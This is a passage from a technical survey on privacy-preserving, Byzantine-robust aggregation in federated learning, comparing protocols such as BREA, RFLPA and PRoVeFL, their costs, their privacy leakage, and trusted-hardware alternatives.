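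The second document, Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues' *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026), covers the messages between clients and servers. The IETF working group issued its last call for comments in September 2025. By December, the draft needed revision and was also waiting for the document on cryptography, according to the history of the version by Pitman, Patton and colleagues (2026). The draft reached version 19 in July 2026.

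Prio3 has five variants, for counts, sums, sums of vectors, histograms and multiple-choice answers. The vector variant can limit each entry, but none can limit a vector's Euclidean (L2) norm. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2024) proposed adding PINE for federated learning. Their last revision, from February 2025, expired that August without the IETF's endorsement. Developers who want two servers to enforce an L2 bound on model updates therefore have to go beyond what the drafts specify.

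## Computing robust aggregation rules under encryption

A norm bound is a condition on a single update, so a client can prove that it meets the bound without knowing what anyone else has sent. Krum and the median compare clients' updates with one another. In the earlier example where five clients hold 1, 2, 3, 5 and 39, the 39 is an outlier only because the other values are small, and the client holding it can't prove whether it is an outlier without seeing them. Computing these rules therefore requires comparing all the hidden updates together.

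Rules that compare updates with a reference, such as FLTrust, can be only partly computed one client at a time. If the server publishes its reference update, a client can prove on its own that its update points in a similar direction, as RiseFL allows. But FLTrust also divides by the sum of all clients' trust scores, which no client knows, and attackers can imitate a published reference.

### Counting the operations

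Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, has the same imbalance as secret sharing: additions are cheap and multiplications are expensive.

Comparing hidden numbers takes even more computation. An ordinary program can determine that 5,812 is larger than 3,990 from the first digit, but a hidden comparison has to process every binary digit, because stopping early would reveal where the numbers differ. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why even a median takes a lot of computation on protected data.

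For n clients and d parameters, Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. That is n(n − 1)/2 distances, each with d squarings. A coordinate-wise median needs d separate sorts of n values. Hidden sorting has to follow a fixed sequence of steps that doesn't depend on the data, and a standard method, Batcher's odd-even mergesort, takes 1,471 compare-and-swap steps for 128 values. With 128 clients and 100,000 parameters, the totals are:

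| Rule | Hidden multiplications | Hidden comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm bound | 12.8 million | 128 |
| Krum | 813 million | About 190,000 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Only those inside the comparisons and swaps | 147 million |

Doubling the number of clients doubles the work for a norm bound but quadruples it for Krum.

Krum needs few comparisons, and a system can avoid doing even those under encryption by revealing the distances to a server, which then ranks the clients as usual. This gives up some privacy. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) uses a distance-based rule instead of a median because it allows this shortcut.

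### Two servers, one of which sees the distances

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, use two servers that follow the protocol and don't collude.

1. Each client splits its update into two shares and sends one to each server.
2. The servers subtract their shares to get shares of the difference between every two updates. They square the differences by Beaver's method, using random numbers prepared in advance.
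3. Only server 2 learns the resulting distances. It runs Krum or another distance-based rule on them and gives each client a weight.
4. Server 2 splits the weights into shares as well, so that server 1 doesn't learn whom it selected. The servers multiply the hidden weights by the hidden updates, and server 1 receives only the weighted sum.

For the client values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 39, server 2 would see squared distances of 1, 4, 16 and 1,444 from the first client to the others, and the corresponding distances for each other client. If Krum is set to tolerate one malicious client, it scores each client by adding up its two smallest distances, which gives 5, 2, 5, 13 and 2,452. Multi-Krum with three selections picks the first three clients, and server 1 learns that their values add up to 6.

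He et al. prove that the output is identical to what the same rule would give on unprotected updates. Each client uploads only twice as much data as it would without protection, and clients can drop out freely.

They also describe the overhead as linear in the number of clients. That is true of the clients' own overhead, but the servers compute a distance for every pair of clients. The timing test used a network with 1.2 million parameters and only five clients, which make ten pairs, whereas 100 clients would make 4,950. If the servers masked each difference separately, as the protocol specifies, each would send the other at least 24 GB per round at four bytes per number. They could reduce this traffic by masking each update once and reusing the mask in every pair, but they would still have to compute all 4,950 distances.

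### BREA: clients compute the distances

So and colleagues designed BREA for a single server. As in EIFFeL, each client splits its whole update into secret shares and sends one to each of the other clients. Each client then computes distances between the shares it holds and sends the results to the server.

This works because multiplying shares of two secrets gives a valid share of the secrets' product, although that share lies on a more complicated curve. Suppose client 1 holds 5 and client 2 holds 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 11.

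| | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of client 1's value | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of client 2's value | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference squared | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Any two shares of an original value reveal it because the shares lie on a straight line, but the server needs all three squares because they lie on a parabola. The parabola through 4, 1 and 0 meets the vertical axis at 9, which is (5 − 2)². The server learns this squared distance without learning the 5 or the 2.

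The clients that receive shares can multiply them without communicating, but the server then needs almost twice as many correct answers as it would for a sum. The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances between updates and announces the clients it has selected. The clients add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server reconstructs the total. If the server selects too few clients, honest clients can refuse to answer.

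Spare shares let the server correct false answers, as in EIFFeL. The guarantee holds if

n ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

where A is the number of malicious clients, m the number selected, D the number of dropouts and T the number of clients who might pool their shares to read someone's update. The main experiment had 40 clients, with A = 12, m = 13 and T = 7, which leaves room for only one dropout. So and colleagues also exclude the case where the server colludes with clients, which the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues covers.

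Every client computes all n(n − 1)/2 distances, so each phone would have to perform the 813 million squarings in the example above. Each client also receives a share of everyone's full update, so traffic grows with the number of clients.

### RFLPA: one reference instead of many pairs

*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) replaces Krum with the trust scores of FLTrust. The server sends the clients its reference update g₀, trained on 200 clean examples in the experiments. Each client rescales its own update to the length of g₀ and splits it into shares. The clients then compute shares of each update's squared length and its dot product with g₀. The server checks the length and turns the dot product into a trust score, and the clients use the scores to compute a weighted sum of the shares. The number of dot products grows in proportion to the number of clients instead of its square.

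RFLPA also uses packed secret sharing, in which one curve hides several numbers at different agreed points. If each curve hides ten entries of an update, a client sends a tenth as many shares. However, packing lowers the tolerance for collusion. With the degree-40 curves used in the experiments, any 31 shares reveal nothing, compared with 40 if each curve hid a single number.

Packing complicates the dot product because the server would recover a separate total for each packed position. For example, if the update is (3, 4, 1, 2), the reference is (1, 1, 2, 0) and each curve packs two entries, the server would recover 3 + 2 = 5 for the first position and 4 + 0 = 4 for the second. To hide these partial results, the clients share them out again and add them together, so the server sees only the dot product, 9.

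Mai and colleagues measured RFLPA and BREA on a digit classifier with 1.6 million parameters. They also ran RFLPA with Krum in place of trust scores, which separates the effect of packing from the effect of the aggregation rule.

| | RFLPA | RFLPA with Krum | BREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client time, 100 clients | 3.4 min | 13.6 min | 44.7 min |
| Client time, 400 clients | 42.6 min | 75.8 min | 294 min |
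| Server time, 100 clients | 6.7 min | 31.8 min | 75.9 min |
| Server time, 400 clients | 26.5 min | 62.8 min | 287 min |
| Traffic per client, 400 clients | 82.5 MB | 82.3 MB | 2,544 MB |

Packing accounts for nearly all the savings in traffic. The choice of rule matters more for computation, at least with 100 clients. Three earlier systems based on homomorphic encryption were much slower, as their servers needed 30 to 37 hours for one round with 100 clients and five to six and a half days with 400.

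With 100 clients, RFLPA takes about as much time and communication as proving a norm bound. Scaling RiseFL's published figures to 1.6 million parameters gives roughly two minutes and 50 MB per client, and 36 minutes for the server. The comparison is rough because the hardware was different. RFLPA's client time also rises steeply as more clients join.

Malicious clients can also lie about the shares they hold for others. With 100 clients per round and polynomials of degree 40, the server can correct at most 29 false answers if everyone stays online, and 19 if 20 clients drop out. In the accuracy tests, up to 30% of clients were attackers, but they only poisoned their updates.

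### Distances that wrap around

BREA and RFLPA both seem exposed to the problem that RoFL and PINE solve with an extra check. The update (10, 1) has a squared length of 101, which is 0 modulo 101. In RFLPA, such an update would pass the length check. In BREA, it would appear to be at distance 0 from an honest client that sent (0, 0).

Both papers assume a modulus large enough to prevent this, but that assumption only covers updates of ordinary size, and attackers can choose larger ones. In BREA's experiments, the paper's own condition implies that the server reads a distance correctly only if it is below about 45. This attack is harder against BREA than against RFLPA, because the attacker's update has to look close to many honest ones at once. A range proof for every entry would prevent the attack, but it would add the overhead of input validation to that of the robust rule.

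### PRoVeFL: decrypting scaled values

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) combines homomorphic encryption with several servers. The servers create a joint public key, and decryption requires all of them. They also create an encrypted random number r that none of them knows.

1. Each client multiplies its update by the encrypted r and divides the result among the servers. With two servers, each handles half of the parameters.
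2. For Krum, the servers subtract every two encrypted updates and square the result.
3. They jointly decrypt these squares, which are all r² times too large.
4. They add up the scaled distances and run Krum on them as usual.

If r is 7, a squared distance of 4 appears as 196 and one of 9 as 441. Krum only compares distances, and scaling preserves their order, so it selects the same client. For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt scaled differences and use their signs to sort the encrypted values. In both cases, the servers avoid comparisons under encryption.

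Kasyap and colleagues report the communication for two servers and 100,000 parameters, in gigabytes:

| Clients | Pairs of clients | L2 norm | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.03 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.18 |

With 200 clients, Krum needs over 26 GB of traffic, about 5,000 times as much as the norm check and 50 times as much as FLTrust. Even this may be an underestimate, because Krum's reported traffic grows in proportion to the number of pairs of clients up to 100 clients, but only doubles between 100 and 200 clients, when the number of pairs quadruples. Proportional growth would have brought it to about 52 GB.

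Kasyap and colleagues measured PRoVeFL's speed-ups, up to 100 times over Prio and 10 times over ELSA, using a loose limit on the largest entry in a client's update, because ELSA doesn't support more complex rules. The speed-ups therefore don't apply to Krum. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, a PRoVeFL client needed 0.73 seconds, compared with 38 for ELSA and 78 for Prio. Each server needed 3.5 seconds, compared with 31 for ELSA and 458 for Prio. The total times for ELSA and Prio match those that Rathee and colleagues published in 2023, so the three systems probably didn't run on the same machine.

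PRoVeFL also lets an honest server check the other servers' work. Clients publish a commitment to every entry of their updates, and the servers test each decrypted result against these commitments. For Krum, the protocol repeats this test for every parameter and every pair of clients, which makes nearly two billion tests with 200 clients and 100,000 parameters. This contradicts Kasyap and colleagues' claim that the work needed for checking in their protocol doesn't depend on the number of clients.

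If a test fails, the honest server stops the round. A malicious client could apparently make a test fail by committing to one number and encrypting another, so PRoVeFL has the same weakness as the systems that can only abort.

The commitments also contain no random mask, so anyone can recover a small entry by trying possible exponents, as RoFL's server does to read the final sum. BREA publishes unmasked commitments too, so both systems would need a different kind of commitment to keep small entries secret.

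### Moving the work to clients

ByzSFL, a system from 2025, has each client compute its own weight and prove that it did so correctly. The server then doesn't have to compute the weights under encryption, and the clients work in parallel. This approach suits rules like FLTrust, where the weight depends on the client's own update and a known reference. A client can't compute its Krum score this way, because it would need the other clients' updates.

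SLVR, also from 2025, checks updates using other clients' private data, so its server, unlike RFLPA's, doesn't need a clean dataset of its own. But some of the clients who supply the data may be malicious, which is also a problem with the voting in BaFFLe.

### Proving that the filter ran honestly

Lesaignoux and colleagues address a server that pretends to filter updates but drops honest clients or keeps malicious ones. In their system, the server proves to clients and outside auditors that it followed the published rule. The server receives every update unencrypted, so the system doesn't protect clients' data from it.

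The rule compares each update with the average of all of them, after rescaling every update to the same length, and keeps those whose cosine similarity reaches a threshold τ. Calculating a cosine requires division and a square root, which are expensive to prove. The server therefore proves an equivalent condition without either. If w is an update of length 1 and v is the average, the condition is

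⟨v, w⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨v, w⟩² ≥ τ²‖v‖²

The proofs don't reveal which clients the server rejected or how many, so attackers can't use rejections to find the threshold. The server can produce the proofs within minutes at the scale tested, and poisoning reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average. Lesaignoux and colleagues expect some of these techniques to carry over to systems that hide updates from the server.

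Cosine similarity ignores length, but the final average uses each accepted update at its original length. An attacker could therefore submit a very large update that passes the filter because its direction is acceptable. This kind of filter seems to need a norm bound as well.

### Is the result safer than a norm bound?

The encrypted systems' own experiments don't settle this question. He et al. focused on overhead and left the choice of defence to others. In BREA's experiments, the attackers sent random vectors with entries of up to two million, which any sensible norm bound would have stopped. Kasyap et al. tested Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust with up to 40% attackers and found little loss of accuracy, but one of their two attacks was a backdoor, which can succeed without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. They also measured the overhead of an L2 norm check but didn't include the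 check in the attack tests.

Mai and colleagues ran the most informative tests. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers:

| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | BREA | RFLPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Random noise | 13% | 47% | 68% | 69% |
| Flipped labels | 59% | 56% | 65% | 69% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 200 in every entry, so a norm bound would have removed almost all of it. The result for flipped labels is more interesting, because those attackers train normally and don't need to send updates with unusually large norms. RFLPA also did well against a backdoor planted in the training data, with 66% accuracy on images containing the trigger, compared with 28% for plain averaging.

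But RFLPA rescales every update to the length of g₀, which is itself a norm bound. Mai and colleagues didn't test this rescaling without the trust scores, so either the rescaling or the scores could be responsible for the improvement. The closest comparison is central differential privacy, which normally clips updates but also adds noise. Central differential privacy reached 63% accuracy against flipped labels and 12% against random noise.

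Trust scores can either reduce or increase an attacker's influence. Suppose ten clients send updates of length 1, the reference g₀ is (1, 0), and one attacker wants to increase the second coordinate. Under a norm bound of 1, the attacker sends (0, 1) and shifts the average by 0.1. Trust scores would give that update no weight. But RFLPA sends g₀ to the clients, so the attacker can send (0.71, 0.71), which gets a score of 0.71 and adds about 0.5 to the second coordinate before the server divides by the total score. The resulting shift is larger than 0.1 if the total score is below about 5.

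If the nine honest clients score 0.9 each, the total is 8.8 and the shift is 0.06, which is smaller than under the norm bound. If their data differs so much from the server's that they score only 0.3 each, the total is 3.4 and the shift is 0.15, which is larger.

These rules have been compared directly without encryption, and the results are relevant here because encryption changes the rules' output only by rounding. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a norm bound did about as well as Multi-Krum against untargeted attacks, which gives little reason to compute distances under encryption for a large population of phones. In backdoor tests by Fenaux and colleagues, norm bounds failed where Krum combined with fine-tuning succeeded. Those tests are closer to a group of hospitals, where the small number of clients also keeps comparing every pair manageable.

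## What robustness checks reveal about clients

In cryptography, a protocol counts as private if nobody learns anything beyond its agreed output. A robustness check can therefore expose clients in two ways. The first is protocol leakage, where a flaw in the protocol lets someone learn more than the agreed output. Better cryptography can fix this. The second is output leakage, where the agreed output itself reveals a lot about a client, even if the cryptography is perfect.

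### Flawed masks

PEFL, a system from 2021, uses two servers to filter encrypted updates. One server can decrypt, so the other masks the updates before passing them on. To find the median of a parameter, the masking server adds the same random number to every client's value, because different numbers would change the order of the values. The decrypting server can therefore calculate the exact differences between the clients' values. If it enrols as a client, it has one of the values and can work out all the others.

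*Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* (Schneider, Suresh and Yalame, 2024) shows that the decrypting server can recover a client's update without even enrolling. In a later step, the masking server multiplies every entry of the update by the same random number, and in another it adds a second random number to every entry. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the numbers are 7 and 20. The decrypting server sees (21, 28) and (23, 24). The second pair shows that the entries differ by 1, and the first shows that they differ by 7 after multiplication, so the multiplier is 7 and the update is (3, 4). Schneider and colleagues first reported this flaw in January 2023, but several later papers repeated the error or reused the design.

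*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar flaw in ShieldFL, another two-server system. ShieldFL compares each update with the previous round's aggregate and hides both with the same noise, so one server can subtract one from the other and get the exact difference. Every client receives the aggregate, so that server needs only one colluding client to expose everyone's updates. Wu and colleagues propose computing on the encrypted updates first and masking only the results, with fresh noise each time. This fixes the leak in the protocol, but one server still learns how similar each update is to the reference, because that similarity is part of the agreed output.

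### When the output is one client's update

Krum is the clearest case of output leakage because it outputs one client's complete update, which the server receives however strong the encryption is. With the client values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 39, Krum returns 2, which is what client 2 sent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected to Krum because a server can partly reconstruct a client's training data from the selected model.

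PRoVeFL, the multi-server system of Kasyap and colleagues, uses this form of Krum and makes the selected update the next change to the shared model. In the two-server protocol of He and colleagues, the server that receives the result doesn't learn which client sent it, but could still identify the client if the update reveals identifying text or photographs.

BREA and the related system *ByzSecAgg* (2023) avoid the problem by using Multi-Krum, which averages several updates. In BREA's main experiment, the output mixed each selected update with 12 others, whereas a plain average would have mixed it with 39.

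*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) measures how far a rule's output can move when one honest client is replaced by another. If no update is longer than C, the outputs of Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can each move by as much as 2C, the greatest possible distance between two such updates. The average of 100 updates can move by at most 0.02C. With an odd number of clients, each entry of the coordinate-wise median is some client's exact value, although different entries usually come from different clients.

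### Decisions and norms

Robust systems also reveal information about individual clients while computing the final result. One system in this table comes from *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025).

| What is revealed | System | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each update passed a check | RoFL, ACORN-detect, Prio, ELSA, PINE | The server or servers |
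| Which clients were accepted | EIFFeL, BREA, Egger and Bitar | The server and the clients |
| The length of each update | RoFL, if it adapts the bound each round | The server |
| The distance between every two updates | BREA, ByzSecAgg, Egger and Bitar | The server |
| The distance between every two updates | He and colleagues | Server 2 only |
| Each update's similarity to a reference | RFLPA, Wu and colleagues | The server, or one of two |
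| Masked values for every parameter | PRoVeFL | All the servers |

A norm check's result reveals almost nothing about honest clients, because they clip their updates and therefore pass. AlphaFL hides even this result from its servers. A rule that compares clients reveals more, because it may exclude an honest client whose data is unusual, such as the client in an earlier experiment whose photographs showed a different airline's planes.

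A malicious server could learn more by choosing the condition that updates must meet. EIFFeL can check any public condition, so the server could check whether one particular entry of each update is positive, learning one yes-or-no answer per client per round. Clients can prevent this by accepting only conditions fixed in advance.

In RoFL's adaptive mode, each client reports the length of its update, which tends to be longer if the client trained for more steps or the model fits its data badly. The server needs only the median of these lengths. It could find the median without seeing any individual length by using the counting method described earlier, with a proof that each hidden answer is 0 or 1.

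### Recovering an update from distances

Distances look harmless because they don't mention any parameter. But a server can recover an update from its distances to updates that it already knows. Suppose an honest client sends (3, 4), and three clients working with the server send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances from the honest update are 25, 20 and 18. Moving the known point from 0 to 1 along a coordinate x changes the squared distance from x² to (x − 1)², which is x² − 2x + 1. The server can therefore calculate

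first entry = (25 − 20 + 1)/2 = 3

second entry = (25 − 18 + 1)/2 = 4

For a model with d parameters, d + 1 known updates are enough for a full recovery, as long as they don't all lie in the same lower-dimensional plane. This is impractical for large models, since a network with 1.6 million parameters would require about 1.6 million colluding clients in one round.

Even a few colluders can learn part of an update. If they submit only the updates (0, 0) and (1, 0), the server can work out that the first entry of the honest client's update is 3 and that the rest has length 4, so the update is either (3, 4) or (3, −4). In a larger model, two colluders can learn the value of any one parameter they choose in every honest client's update that round. For many language models, they could use this to test which clients had typed a particular word.

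The threat models of BREA and of Egger and Bitar rule this out by assuming that the server doesn't collude with clients. He and colleagues allow the server to collude with malicious clients in one passage but assume in another that it has no incentive to. They also call the leakage marginal for large networks. That is reasonable if the server knows none of the updates, because rotating all the updates together would leave every distance unchanged. It is less reassuring if the server can enrol a few phones of its own, because it would then know their updates.

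A server also learns more about clients if it sees both the distances between their updates and the aggregated result. Suppose Multi-Krum selects clients A, B and C, which hold 1, 2 and 3. The distances show that B is midway between A and C, and the result shows that the three values sum to 6. B must therefore hold 2, and A and C must hold 1 and 3 in some order. With more parameters, many more arrangements are possible, but the server still learns how far each selected update is from the average. BREA's single server sees both the distances and the result, while He and colleagues' protocol gives the distances to one server and the result to the other.

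Separate distances for each parameter are far more dangerous than a single combined distance. *PriRoAgg* (2024) reports that Trust-ZKFL reveals these separate distances if parties collude. A colluder at (0, 0) would then see the distances 3 and 4, but not their signs. A second colluder at (1, 1) would see 2 and 3, which shows that the client is at (3, 4). Two colluders are enough for a model of any size.

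*PriRoAgg* says only that ordinary distances could help a curious server reconstruct updates, so the evidence for this threat is calculation rather than a demonstrated attack. Its own framework sets a stricter standard, allowing a server to learn only the totals of agreed statistics across clients.

### Mixing updates before choosing one

Egger and Bitar let the server learn distances but prevent Krum from revealing an individual client's update. They replace each client's update with the sum of the n − b updates nearest to it, including its own, where b is the largest number of malicious clients allowed. With the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 39 and b = 1, the first four clients all get the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11, and the last gets 39 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 49. Krum then selects 11, which is the sum of the four honest values rather than any one of them.

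Their definition of privacy allows the server to learn only the final result, the distances between clients' updates and the distances between the mixtures. They prove that the server learns nothing else, however much computing power it has.

The server learns nothing new from the distances between mixtures. All mixtures contain the same number of updates, so the distance between two of them follows from the distances between the updates, which the server already has. In the example, the mixtures 49 and 11 differ by 38 because one contains the 39 where the other contains the 1. Mixing therefore solves Krum's output problem without revealing more, but a server that breaks the rules and colludes with clients can still use the distances as described above.

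### Similarity scores

A similarity score reveals one number about each client per round. Its meaning depends on the reference, which the server supplies in RFLPA. If a malicious server used (1, 0) as its reference, an update of (3, 4) would score 3/5 = 0.6, which is the update's first entry divided by its length. The server could probe a different entry each round by changing the reference.

Clients would notice a reference that was zero almost everywhere. They would find a probe hidden in an ordinary-looking update much harder to recognise, because they can't check the data the server claims to have trained it on. RFLPA does hide the lengths of the clients' updates, since clients rescale them.

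### What a shared multiplier leaves visible

PRoVeFL's servers see values for every parameter, multiplied by a secret number r. In each round, r is the same for all clients and parameters, so multiplication hides the scale of the values but not their ratios. Kasyap and colleagues acknowledge this because their method depends on the ratios surviving.

With FLTrust, this exposes a client's entire update apart from its scale. The servers decrypt each entry of the update multiplied by r and by the matching entry of the reference. If the update is (3, 4), the reference is (2, 5) and r is 7, they get 42 and 140. They have the reference, so they can divide by 2 and 5 to get (21, 28), which is the update multiplied by 7. Any entry that was 0 is still 0, so with many language models the servers can also tell which words a client typed.

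The simplest image reconstruction attack still works too, because it divides one part of a gradient by another and the multiplier cancels.

Kasyap and colleagues offer a proof that the decrypted values reveal nothing about the updates, but they consider only one parameter at a time. Because the masked values share a multiplier, they don't look random together, even if each one does by itself.

They do address a client that colludes with a server. Such a client knows its own value, so it could divide the masked value by it and recover r. To prevent this, they add a random amount to every masked value. The amount has to be small enough to preserve the order of the clients' values, so it seems too small to protect them.

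Suppose all values are whole numbers, r is 1,000 and the added amounts are below 500. Two colluding clients know that their values differ by 40, and the server sees this difference as 40,300. Dividing 40,300 by 40 gives an estimate of 1,007.5 for r. If an honest client's value differs from a colluder's by 12, the server might see 12,210. Dividing this by 1,007.5 gives 12.1, which rounds to the correct answer even though the colluders never learn r exactly. Kasyap and colleagues don't test an attack of this kind.

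### Sums that differ by one client

Rejecting a client changes which updates the server adds up. If three clients hold updates of 12, 7 and 30, the sum is 49. If the server also obtains the sum without client 3, which is 19, it can subtract 19 from 49 to get client 3's update, 30.

The server in zPROBE appears to be able to work out a single client's update. It learns the average update of every random group, and therefore the sum of all the updates, before it drops the clients that fail its check and sums the rest. If it drops only one client, the difference between the two sums is that client's update. Exposing a malicious client's update does no harm, but an honest client with unusual data could also fail the check.

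A minimum number of clients per sum, like the one in ELSA, doesn't stop an attacker from learning a single client's update. If the minimum is 50, the attacker could still get a sum over 100 clients and another over 99 of them, then subtract to find the remaining client's update. The minimum also doesn't protect a client if the other 49 in the sum are the attacker's accomplices. A system is safer if it checks all the updates first and releases only one sum of them, as ELSA does.

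Even then, the server gets another sum in the next round, usually from a different set of clients. Clients' updates change between rounds, so subtracting one sum from the other no longer gives an exact answer, but it can still give a useful estimate.

### What the plain sum already reveals

Secure aggregation without any robustness check also has output leakage, since the server learns the sum. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured it as mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. Under certain assumptions about the gradients, one round of federated SGD reveals at most

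C₀d*/((N − 1)b) + (d*/2) log(N/(N − 1))

about a single client's update. Here N is the number of clients, b is the number of examples each uses, d* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and C₀ is a constant that depends on their distribution. For large N, doubling the number of clients roughly halves the bound. With 20 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the estimated leakage was less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of data.

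The theorem assumes that everyone follows the protocol and all clients draw their data from the same distribution. We can therefore infer little from it about a client with unusual data, whose contribution may stand out in the sum. The estimated leakage also grew with the number of training rounds.

By this measure, selecting updates itself reduces privacy. If Multi-Krum averages 13 updates instead of 40, the bound becomes about three times as large. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem doesn't cover updates selected for their similarity.

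Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, demonstrated an attack that compares sums from different rounds. The server trains a linear model that turns an update into a few numbers meant to indicate some property of a client. Because the model is linear, its output for a sum of updates is the sum of its outputs for the individual updates. Suppose one of these numbers is 3 for clients A and B together, 1 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. Then it is (3 + 1 − 2)/2 = 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. In practice, each client's numbers vary from round to round, so the server looks for the values that best fit all the rounds.

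The attack identified clients whose training data included a particular example. The server followed the protocol throughout, so clients had no way to detect the attack. The attack requires clients to take part repeatedly, which is normal for hospitals but less common for phones.

Kerkouche and colleagues used the same method to find clients that were trying to lower the model's accuracy. This weakens the claim that secure aggregation hides attackers, at least for untargeted attacks over many rounds. But a server can also use this method to trace private information to a client.

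### When the server sends out different models

A malicious server can learn far more from a sum by giving clients different models. In a 2022 attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends every client except its target a model in which one layer is inactive. Those clients' gradients for that layer are zero, so the sum for that layer contains only the target's gradient. A norm check doesn't prevent this, because zeros are within any bound.

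*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) extended this to many clients at once. The server inserts extra layers into the model and customises them so that each client's gradients end up in a different part of the sum. In a test with 100 clients holding 64 images each, the server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images in a single round of federated averaging and could tell which client each came from. Across several datasets it recovered 76–86% of the images, while earlier attacks recovered less than 1% in this setting.

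Clients can detect both attacks by comparing hashes of the models they received, as ACORN suggests. But this doesn't stop a server from sending everyone the same malicious model. One earlier attack does this, adding a layer designed to keep images separate. It works on sums of updates from federated SGD, although the layer often has to be very large. To prevent such attacks, clients have to check the model's design as well as its hash.

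### Poisoning the model to steal data

Clients can also use poisoning to attack one another's privacy. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a client that looks like an ordinary poisoner to the server but mainly aims to reconstruct other clients' training images. It combines manipulated updates with gradient inversion, which searches for images that would produce the gradients the client has observed.

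Poisoning may help expose training data because it keeps the model from improving. Gradients reveal the most about that data early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes.

Yue and colleagues tested robust aggregation rules on the server and noise added by the clients. Neither reliably stopped the attack, and in some cases a defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%. This may be because a robust rule can discard or down-weight many honest updates, so the remaining ones are mixed with fewer others. Secure aggregation wouldn't solve this, since the attacker is a client and works from the shared model.

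## Inspecting updates inside trusted hardware

Robust rules are slow under encryption because the server has to compute on numbers it can't read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids this by isolating part of the server from its operator. Clients encrypt their updates for a program inside the TEE. The program decrypts them, runs Krum, a trimmed mean or any other rule, and gives the operator only the result. The TEE doesn't change what the result reveals. Krum's result is one client's complete update, so the operator would still see that update.

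Intel SGX, the oldest technology discussed here, isolates part of a program, called an enclave, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX isolate a whole virtual machine.

### What a client checks before it sends an update

A client needs to know which program will decrypt its update, and it finds out through remote attestation. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, describe the steps in a Meta system built on SGX:

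1. The operator publishes the program's code and its hash.
2. The TEE produces a signed report, called a quote. It contains the hash of the program that is running, a hash of its settings, and the TEE's half of a Diffie–Hellman key agreement.
3. The client checks the quote and stops if anything is wrong.
4. The client completes the key agreement and sends its data encrypted with the resulting key.

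Each check in step 3 blocks a different trick. The signature traces back to the chip maker, and without it any computer could pass as a TEE. The program's hash rules out a genuine TEE running a program that logs updates. Checking the settings prevents an operator from starting the right program with the noise set to zero. The key has to be part of the quote, or the operator could forward a genuine quote with its own key.

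A matching hash is reassuring only if somebody has read the code it was computed from. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes a Google system in which phones can require proof that a program's signature appears in a public log run by an independent non-profit. Outsiders can then list every program that any phone would accept and rebuild each one from its source code to confirm the hash.

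Phones in this system use attestation to verify only one program, the ledger, which holds the decryption keys. Every upload carries a policy that names the programs allowed to process it and how many times they may do so. The ledger verifies those programs in the same way and releases keys only if the policy allows it. A phone can therefore upload its data and disconnect before the processing starts.

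### Fitting a robust rule into 93 megabytes

*SEAR* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) ran Byzantine-robust aggregation inside SGX. Memory was a major obstacle at the time. *S3ML* (2020), a paper on running models in SGX, puts the protected memory at 128 MB, of which programs could use about 93 MB. A hundred updates with a million four-byte entries each take up 400 MB. An enclave can move data to ordinary memory and back, but this is slow because the processor has to check that nobody has altered the data.

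A plain average needs each update only once, but Krum and the median need data from many updates at the same time. SEAR therefore has two ways of storing updates, and it uses sampling to reduce the work of detecting malicious clients. On a local network, it aggregated updates four to six times faster than an earlier secure aggregation system while also providing Byzantine robustness.

### Sending masked distances to a GPU

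In *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021) keep the updates in an SGX enclave but use two graphics processors (GPUs) outside it to compute the distances for Multi-Krum.

1. For each client's update Wᵢ, the enclave prepares a random vector Rᵢ. It chooses these vectors so that the squared distance between any two of them is the same number, C.
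2. It sends Wᵢ + Rᵢ to GPU 1 and Wᵢ − Rᵢ to GPU 2.
3. Each GPU computes the squared distances between the masked updates it received.
4. The enclave adds the two results for each pair of clients, which gives 2‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖² + 2C.

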